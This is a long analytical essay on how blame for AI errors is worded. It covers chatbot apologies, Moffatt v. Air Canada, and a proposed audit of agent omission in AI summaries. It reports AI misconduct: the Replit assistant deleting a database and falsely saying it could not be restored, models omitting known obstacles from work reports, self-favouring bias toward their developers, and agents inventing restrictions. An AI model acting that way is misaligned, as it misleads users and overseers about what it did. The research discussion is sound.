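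In the October 2026 commentary *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix*, Brinsa worries that when a product seems to have a rich inner life, "the people selling it quietly drop out of the picture." Brinsa points out that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude calls the company "ultimately responsible" for the model. A user who reads only Claude's apology won't see that statement.

The worry is plausible, and mock jurors in the study discussed in the previous section assigned some fault to AI systems that could never pay. But the Replit incident is a poor example of a company escaping attention. The AI's confession was so dramatic that it helped turn a customer's complaint into international news, and Masad announced new safeguards within days. A flat "The data was deleted" might have served the company much better. The risk is probably greater with the many small errors that journalists never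 hear about, where a user reads "I'm sorry, I made a mistake," fixes the problem and never contacts the company.

### "Claude made an error in my writeup"

People can also blame the AI systems they use. In *The agentic passive voice* (Irrational Exuberance, April 1, 2026), the software executive Will Larson jokes that a sentence is passive "whenever the actor in a sentence is a model." His examples include "Claude made an error in my writeup" and "Gemini didn't write tests."

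These sentences are active, and so is "my software didn't compile," which Larson offers as an ordinary passive. The post uses "passive" for any sentence that is unclear about who acted, the loose sense that Zwicky complained about in 2009. But the joke has a serious point. "Claude made an error in my writeup" names an agent and can be completely true, but it leaves out the person who submitted the writeup, except in the word "my." The Los Angeles officer, similarly, appeared only as the owner of a bullet.

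Larson doesn't say who is missing from the sentence. Claude wrote something false, and then a person handed it in, perhaps without reading it. "Claude made an error in my writeup, and I didn't catch it" reports both events. The shorter version leaves out the person's part, which may be what a manager cares about, because the manager can ask an employee to check more carefully next time.

The shorter version, "Claude made an error", is sometimes fair. If Claude changed a figure after the author had approved the final text, the author may have had no reasonable chance to notice. It would also be odd to blame a junior employee whose manager had ordered everyone to use the tool and left no time for checking, but both "Claude made an error" and "I didn't catch it" leave out the manager's role. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article had already written "It's not my fault! AI did it!" to show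 why programmers might like having AI as a scapegoat.

### Whether an apology restores trust

How a company's assistant words an apology affects whether customers keep trusting it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested this with a social chatbot called Drew that gave people wrong information. The correction came from Drew, a webpage or another chatbot presented as an expert.

People corrected their beliefs equally well no matter who delivered the correction, but only self-correction preserved their view of Drew as trustworthy and expert. A social connection between the user and Drew made a correction more effective only when Drew delivered it. Participants took Drew's willingness to admit the error as a sign of honesty, though some said their trust hadn't fully recovered.

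That judgment of honesty makes sense for people, because someone who volunteers "I was wrong about that" risks embarrassment, and people who take that risk are probably more careful in general. A chatbot takes no such risk. Its correction shows that it can produce the right answer at least once, but it may give the next user the original wrong answer in the same confident tone. Drew's own correction therefore gave participants only weak evidence that Drew had changed, though the webpage's correction gave them none.

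*Who's Sorry Now*, which compares rote, empathic and explanatory apologies, also reviews earlier research on whether a machine should accept the blame. Explanations that accept responsibility tend to preserve trust better than ones that shift it, and apologies that take full blame and express empathy make a machine seem more intelligent and likable. However, Kim and Song found that machinelike agents restored trust better when they attributed a mistake to their surroundings, whereas humanlike agents did better when they attributed it to themselves.

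This exception should make people cautious about wording an assistant's apologies to increase trust. Which explanation worked better depended on how human the machine seemed, which has nothing to do with what went wrong. A company that simply followed this result would have a humanlike chatbot say "I made a mistake" and a less humanlike one say "the network failed" after the same error.

Trust in a chatbot is also separate from blame. Somebody can forgive Drew and still want its maker to pay, or give up on Drew without thinking about its maker. In one of the earlier studies, the explanation classed as accepting responsibility cited the failure of an internal module, so an explanation can be classed that way without mentioning any person. Researchers studying blame would have to ask participants about the company separately, and preferably ask how much it should pay, since a confession might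 lower that amount while raising ratings of the chatbot's honesty.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

"The data was deleted" leaves out who acted, but the reader still learns that something happened and can ask about it. If a report never mentions the deletion, the reader doesn't know to ask, and changing the grammar of its sentences wouldn't add the missing information.

OpenAI found a problem of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. In two of the tests behind OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that the models are more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work." The word "known" distinguishes these omissions from cases where an assistant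 never noticed the missing file.

Scoring an assistant's reports by whether they name an agent can favor the worse report. Suppose a user asks an assistant to add up a year's sales from four quarterly files, and one file is missing. "I added up the sales figures" is active and names the assistant as the agent, but it leaves out the missing file, which could cost the user a lot of money. "One file was missing, so the total covers only three quarters" doesn't identify who lost the file, but it's a far better report.

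OpenAI's wording varies between "deception" and "omit." OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception," where a blocker is something that prevents a task from being finished. "Deception" suggests that the model meant to mislead someone, while "omit" doesn't. If both terms refer to the same behavior, readers who see only one term will probably judge the model quite differently from readers who see only the other.

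The company also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding assistant, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when prompted. But the honesty of a report may then depend on instructions that the user never sees, and another company could build a product on the same model without them.

The models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but their reporting got worse in one respect. A manager who had only the assistants' reports couldn't tell whether fewer mentions of trouble meant that less had gone wrong or that the assistants had left more out.

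### Can a confession be evidence?

In its confession, the Replit assistant wrongly told Lemkin that Replit couldn't roll back the database, meaning return it to an earlier saved state, and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. He later told Fortune that, with more experience of such tools, he "would have challenged that."

An assistant can overstate the damage it caused because it loses nothing by exaggerating. People may still believe it, because they tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker and reasonably assume that nobody confesses to more than they did. Lemkin had accused the assistant of something terrible, and "I destroyed everything" fits that conversation better than "it may be possible to restore the data." Believing the worse version could have harmed Lemkin if he had rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them.

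The assistant's claims also differ in how easily somebody could check them.

| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live database. | Look at the database and the record of commands | Masad confirmed it |
| Nobody could restore the data. | Try to restore it | False |
| It "panicked instead of thinking." | No simple check | Unknown |

The claim about panic is the weakest evidence of the three. In the comments on the Tom's Hardware article, one reader asked how an AI could panic. Another replied that a model asked for its reasons looks for something plausible in its training text, which contains many human excuses. The reply describes the danger fairly but may go too far, because a model could have some access to what was happening inside it when it made the mistake.

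In October 2025, Anthropic researchers planted a known concept in models' internal activity and checked whether the models noticed. Brinsa summarizes the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed about 20 percent of the time, and the researchers called the ability highly unreliable. Opus 4.1 is now an old model, so the figure may well be different for current ones.

In another experiment, the researchers forced the word "bread" into one of Claude's answers, where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude usually apologized and called the word an accident. The researchers then planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier activity, as though it had already been thinking about bread. When asked again, Claude accepted the word as intentional and explained it by mentioning a short story it supposedly had in mind.

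Brinsa rightly takes this as a warning about confident accounts of motives the model never had. But the result also suggests that Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity, because the researchers changed the answer by altering that activity. If Claude had just made up an excuse from the visible text, its answer would not have changed. Its account of why it erred is therefore worth investigating but not reliable on its own, since such accounts are sometimes remembered and sometimes invented, and the tone is the same either way.

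The useful evidence about Lemkin's database was the record of commands, the assistant's permissions and the result of trying the rollback. Investigators could get all of this without asking the assistant how it felt. It would also lead them to ask, as another Tom's Hardware reader did, why the AI had access to live databases at all.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A court or tribunal may have to decide who pays for a chatbot's error whether or not the chatbot's output acknowledges the error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal that hears small claims considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who had relied on the airline's chatbot for information about reduced fares after a death in the family. The information was wrong, and Moffatt had to pay the full fare.

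Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives," a group that included the chatbot, and it didn't explain why. "Agent" has its legal meaning here, someone who acts on another's behalf. The tribunal concluded that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." News reports often present the tribunal's paraphrase as the airline's own argument. In an email discussion among Daly and other legal scholars, Kelvin Low picked out the tribunal's passage as one of the two most important in the ruling.

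The tribunal rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and wouldn't have taken the last-minute flight at the full price.

The decision required the airline to pay, but it is still accurate to make the chatbot the grammatical agent, as in "The chatbot gave Moffatt the wrong information." An apology from the chatbot wouldn't have changed the airline's obligation, though it might have persuaded a less determined customer to drop the matter.

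This small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. Apparently neither side presented evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore settled the dispute between the airline and its customer without considering whether a software supplier should share the cost.

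## An audit of how assistants word blame

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI assistants are more likely to leave out who acted for some people or companies than for others. Researchers have built most of the tools for such an audit, though, and a few have tested whether models favor the companies that made them. The untested design proposed below combines their methods. An auditor would ask assistants to summarize pairs of texts that differ only in who acted, count how often the summaries leave that person or company out, and test how the difference affects readers.

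### Do models favor their own developers?

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, came closest to such an audit. They tested 21 models from seven AI companies on 206 news stories, each bad for one of those companies, using 25 prompts. One prompt only asked for a summary, while another asked whether the company should replace its leaders. Other models then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how favorable its tone and content were and on how much damaging information it left out.

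Every model discussed every story, so Finke and Casper could compare what xAI's models and other companies' models wrote about the same xAI scandal. Comparing answers about xAI's scandals with answers about Google's would be unfair, because some stories are worse than others.

| Company | How much its models favored it |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
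| Alibaba | 0.00 |
| Meta | 0.00 |
| Google | −0.01 |

A score of 1 would mean a company's models were as favorable as possible about its own scandals and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else's. No usable model could get close to that, so 0.15 is a bigger bias than it looks. The three lowest scores were not significantly different from zero.

These scores combine tone, content and missing information, so they don't show how much of the bias came from omissions. The rating for missing information also covered any omitted damaging detail, not only who was responsible. The summary "customers' data leaked" includes the damaging event but leaves out which company leaked the data.

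Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, changed a single detail of a question instead. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

The two studies agree about Claude but not about GPT, although OpenAI's score was the smallest of the first study's four significant scores. The questions were very different, so both results could be right. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude first, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

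An earlier set of experiments, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), found that models in word-association tasks overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. None of this research counted how often models name the agent responsible for an event. A model could prefer its developer in all of these ways and still name the developer whenever the developer did something wrong.

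### Step 1: Change only who acted

The auditor would write short reports in pairs, changing the actor and nothing else.

| Comparison | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Officer or civilian | An off-duty officer backed a truck into a cyclist. | A plumber backed a truck into a cyclist. |
| Company or employee | The clinic deleted the patient's file. | A receptionist deleted the patient's file. |
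| Human or AI system | A pharmacist entered the wrong dose. | The pharmacy's AI system entered the wrong dose. |
| Own developer or rival | The model's developer billed customers twice. | A rival developer billed customers twice. |

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used this method on 617 real records from a London council. A language model swapped the gender of the person in each record, and software discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched. Four models then summarized both versions. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's health problems than women's and described them more directly, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences.

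Swapping an officer for a civilian is harder because it can change what the event means. A civilian who answers an emergency call and draws a gun isn't comparable to an officer who does the same. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because of a similar problem. The auditor should choose events that could involve either person, such as a traffic accident or a dog bite, even though this excludes the police shootings that people care about most.

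*Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows how a comparison can mislead when its cases are not closely matched. In one comparison, AI agents working in a chain correctly traced a defect 13 percent of the time when it came from their own company's part of the chain and 44 percent of the time when it came from another company's. This apparent loyalty to their employers disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the defect. An agent at the point where the defect entered saw it arrive in its incoming material, so it blamed whoever was upstream.

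A model may treat an invented story about a real AI company as doubtful. Finke and Casper found signs of doubt in 22 percent of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9 percent of their answers about other companies, even though the stories were real. For this comparison, it would be better to use real news and have several companies' models summarize each story.

### Step 2: Count the missing agents

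The main measure is the omission rate:

**Omission rate = summaries that leave out an agent the source states ÷ all summaries whose source states one**

The audit measures how much this rate differs between the two actors, such as the officer and the plumber. An assistant that omits each of them 30 percent of the time has a difference of zero, so the auditor should publish both rates as well. Having people summarize the same texts would also help, since an assistant that omits officers more often than plumbers may be no worse than a human writer.

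The auditor should score whole summaries, because writers often name the person in one sentence and describe the act in another. The television study included roughly 58,000 stories about killings by civilians, and every story named the suspect. According to *Officer-Involved*, only 1,735 of the sentences that described a killing contained the suspect's name. An auditor who scored only those sentences could wrongly conclude that the stories had left out the suspects' names.

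A summary can pass without a personal name, as in "an officer hit a cyclist", but "an officer-involved collision" fails because it leaves out what the officer did. If the source describes two agents, such as a chatbot that gave bad advice and a company that had switched off its safety checks, the auditor should score each separately. Summaries that leave out the whole event also count as omissions but need their own label.

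Omissions are hard for software to find because there is nothing in the summary to check. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) changed a fact in the source and measured how much less likely a model then found the same summary. The drop should be larger if the summary includes the fact. Given one summary that omitted a fact and one that included it, their method picked out the omission about 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when they allowed for the effect of merely rephrasing the source, the scores fell to around 60 percent, which isn't good enough for an audit of phrasing.

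Semantic role labeling, which the television study used to mark who did what to whom, is more suitable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, trained a small Llama model for this task, and it scored about 86 out of 100 on a standard English test, compared with 7 without the training. On another test, a trained model scored 89 on text like its training material and 81 on text unlike it. These scores require every boundary and role to match exactly, so finding the agent alone may be easier. But the software would also mark "the truck" as the agent in "The truck hit the cyclist," so someone still has to compare its answer with the source.

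Simple grammar rules are even less reliable. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) applied them to research about AI in universities and found 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent, but cautions that these counts aren't precise. It also found nominalizations more important than deleted actors, since a sentence like "Verification is essential" can sound responsible while leaving out who should verify anything.

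People therefore need to check a sample of the software's labels. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) shows how to use such a check. Three language models voted on whether each of 15,499 news summaries pushed a particular interpretation of the story. Human experts who labeled 320 of the summaries agreed with 78 percent of the models' "framed" labels, but considered 16 percent of the "not framed" summaries to be framed. The researchers used these two figures to correct the framing rates for all 27 summarization systems, and found that many of the larger models framed stories more often than human writers did.

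The auditor should make this correction separately for each actor, since the software could be better at recognizing plumbers than officers. Rickman tested three sentiment tools on the original records before using them on the summaries. One scored otherwise identical texts differently depending on the person's gender, so Rickman dropped it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor writes 40 pairs of reports about an officer or a plumber and has an assistant summarize each report ten times. The numbers in this example are invented.

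| Invented result | Officer | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries whose source states who acted | 400 | 400 |
| Summaries that leave the agent out | 92 | 60 |
| Omission rate | 23% | 15% |

The audited difference is 23 − 15 = 8 percentage points. If the 800 summaries were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. But ten summaries of one report will tend to resemble each other, so the auditor should calculate the difference within each of the 40 pairs and check how much it varies between pairs. For the same total number of summaries, 200 pairs with two summaries per report would be better than 40 pairs with ten.

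Labeling errors can also change the result. If software had produced these counts with the same error rates as the models in *Frame In, Frame Out*, the corrected omission rates would be about 30 and 26 percent, and the difference would shrink from 8 points to 5. People could instead read all 800 summaries, which would take one person about 13 hours at a minute each.

### When the source doesn't say who did it

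Naming somebody every time is the easiest way to get a low omission rate, but it could wrong an innocent person when it's unclear who was responsible. If a man is shot dead after an argument with his neighbor and the source doesn't establish who fired, "He was shot" is a better sentence than "The neighbor shot him."

The audit therefore needs a second set of reports, in which the officer or plumber is present but the text doesn't establish who acted. The *invented-agent rate* is the share of summaries of these reports that name someone as the doer anyway. Here are more made-up numbers for the same assistant, before and after its developer tells it to "always say who did it."

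| Invented result | Officer | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate, before | 23% | 15% |
| Omission rate, after | 4% | 4% |
| Invented agents, before | 4 of 200 (2%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Invented agents, after | 24 of 200 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Under the new instruction, the difference between the actors has gone and hardly any summary leaves out an agent, but the number of false accusations has risen from 18 to 48. If an audit measured only omissions, the instruction would look like a complete success. It is better to report the two rates separately, because combining them into one score would require deciding how many omissions are as bad as one false accusation, and a newspaper and a court might reasonably disagree about that.

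AI assistants sometimes add claims that their sources don't support. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one person checked 51 pairs of AI summaries of clinical trials for faults such as wrong numbers. Claims with no basis in the trial record were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. This result is a reason to investigate how often assistants invent culprits, though one reader and one medical subject aren't enough to establish the rate.

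An assistant can also replace the right agent with the wrong one. *InFi-Check* (2026), a system for checking AI-written text against its source, classifies such swaps as "entity errors." The wrong agent may be the assistant itself. *XYEval* (2026) gave AI agents misleading advice and found that they often presented it as their own idea. Phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. If an assistant followed a user's bad suggestion and later wrote "I decided to delete the folder," it would name an agent but misreport whose idea it was.

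Unproven accusations also need separate treatment. If the source says that police *believe* the neighbor fired, a summary should mention the neighbor and preserve the uncertainty, not state as fact that "the neighbor shot him."

### Step 3: Show the summaries to readers

The first two steps show what assistants write. To find out whether that wording changes how readers assign blame, the auditor would take summaries that left out the agent and make the smallest edit that puts the agent back. Each reader would see one version, rate the person's blame, choose a penalty and then retell the event, as participants did in the police experiment.

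Both versions should describe the same actor. Many people already have strong opinions about the police, so comparing blame for an officer with blame for a plumber would mix the effect of those opinions with the effect of the wording.

The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect to be detected. The usual target is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, so the experiment would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five, and would give a false alarm one time in twenty if there were no effect.

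| Effect to detect | Where an effect of this size comes from | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.53 | Blame in the restaurant fire story | About 56 |
| *d* = 0.2 | A small effect by convention | About 392 |
| A fall from 69% to 60% | A 9-point fall, as in the police experiment | About 440 |
| *d* = 0.06 | The average of Posavec's 13 stories | About 4,400 |

For the rows with a *d*, the number of readers needed per group is roughly 15.7 divided by *d* squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many readers. An auditor who recruited 56 people per group, based on the effect in the restaurant fire study, would probably miss a smaller effect.

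In the invented example, the assistant omitted the agent in 23 percent of its summaries about officers and 15 percent of those about plumbers. It is better to measure this 8-point gap and the effect of a single omission separately and multiply them, which takes far fewer readers than testing the gap's effect directly. A direct test would give one group a random selection of the assistant's summaries about officers, give another group the same summaries with just enough agents restored to lower the omission rate to 15 percent, and compare the averages. If each omission lowers the chance that a reader holds the officer responsible by 9 points, the averages would differ by only 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 points, and detecting that difference would take about 65,000 readers per group.

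A fall of 0.72 points would mean that about 7 fewer readers in every 1,000 held the officer responsible. Nobody would notice this from a few summaries, but an assistant with a million readers would change about 7,000 judgments. The estimate depends on the 9-point figure, which comes from a single news story.

The main reason to use many scenarios is that the effect of wording can vary from story to story. An auditor who tested only the drone story from Posavec's study would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only the cake story. Recruiting more readers doesn't solve this problem. If the true effect varies across stories with a standard deviation of 0.1, an experiment with one story could miss the average effect by 0.2 even with unlimited readers, while one with 25 stories would usually come within 0.04.

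### Obstacles to an audit

An outside auditor can test an assistant on invented reports at any time. But to check the reports it writes in actual use, the auditor needs the source, the first draft and the final version, and some products don't save drafts.

Models also change quickly. In the study by Finke and Casper, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.13 for favoring its own company and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.05, so an audit of one would have been misleading about the other. The auditor should record the exact version, the date and the model's instructions, and repeat the test after each release. Testing finished products would also be worthwhile, because a company can add instructions that the underlying model doesn't have.

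The newest models were the least biased at all four companies with a significant result. This could be real progress, but it could also mean that newer models are better at recognizing a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in at least 23 answers. In one, Sonnet wrote that the user might be checking whether it would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic. Finke and Casper suggest basing the prompts on real users' questions, which would make a test harder to spot.

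### Do style rules and instructions work?

In August 2020, the Associated Press told reporters to avoid "officer-involved" and be specific about what happened. If police use the term, reporters should ask who did the shooting, and if they can't find out, they should say so. This is also a good rule for AI assistants, because it discourages both leaving out who did something and making it up.

It is less clear whether this worked for reporters. HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can't Stop Describing Police Violence As 'Officer-Involved' Incidents* counted the phrase in about 136,000 articles from 35 newspapers on deaths and injuries caused by police.

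| Period | Articles that used "officer-involved" |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 5% |
| 2010 | 11% |
| 2019 | 15% |
| Early 2020 | 17–20% |
| May 2020, when police killed George Floyd | 8% |
| April 2021 | About 5% |
| August 2021 | 8% |

HuffPost concludes that the guidance didn't work, because use of the phrase rose again in 2021. That seems too harsh, since 8 percent is less than half the rate in early 2020. But the guidance can't have caused most of the fall, which happened before August 2020, as newspapers published many articles about Floyd's murder and the protests. The count also includes quotations from officials, which reporters can't reword.

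A newspaper has to persuade each reporter to follow a rule, while a company can include it in the instructions its assistant receives with every request. Some evidence suggests that such instructions work on related problems. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that AI agents write for themselves during long tasks. Some summaries included restrictions that nobody had imposed. The agents' instructions had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that explained where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent, and on a separate set of tasks from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. The agents still asked for approval about as often when they needed it.

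This is encouraging because the instruction reduced inventions without making the agents ignore real requirements. An instruction about blame would similarly have to reduce omissions without adding false accusations. But an instruction that works in one product may fail in another. Betley and colleagues had coding assistants grade answers labeled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. Telling the assistants to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

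Training is another option. Pastorino and Moosavi found that models with extra training on human-written BBC summaries framed stories less often than the same models without it. Those models are now old, and training on human summaries could teach a model human habits, such as writing "officer-involved shooting."

A more modest remedy is to show people two wordings side by side. Bender and Inie's guide to writing about AI does this, pairing "the model shows bias" with "the model reflects bias," for example. They describe the work as noticing a wording, finding an alternative and making a habit of it, but they don't test whether it changes what readers think. An assistant could offer an editor "The cyclist was hit by a truck" next to "An off-duty officer backed a truck into the cyclist," along with the source sentence that supports the second version, so the editor would at least see that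 there was a choice. To test this, an auditor could give some editors one wording and others both, then compare the omission and invented-agent rates in what they publish.

Any remedy could also have a different effect once it becomes common. *Officer-Involved* acknowledges that its participants may have read the story with the media's usual wording in mind, and that readers might draw different conclusions if news wording changed systematically. If every assistant named the agent whenever the source did, a sentence that left the agent out would suggest much more strongly that nobody knew who had acted.
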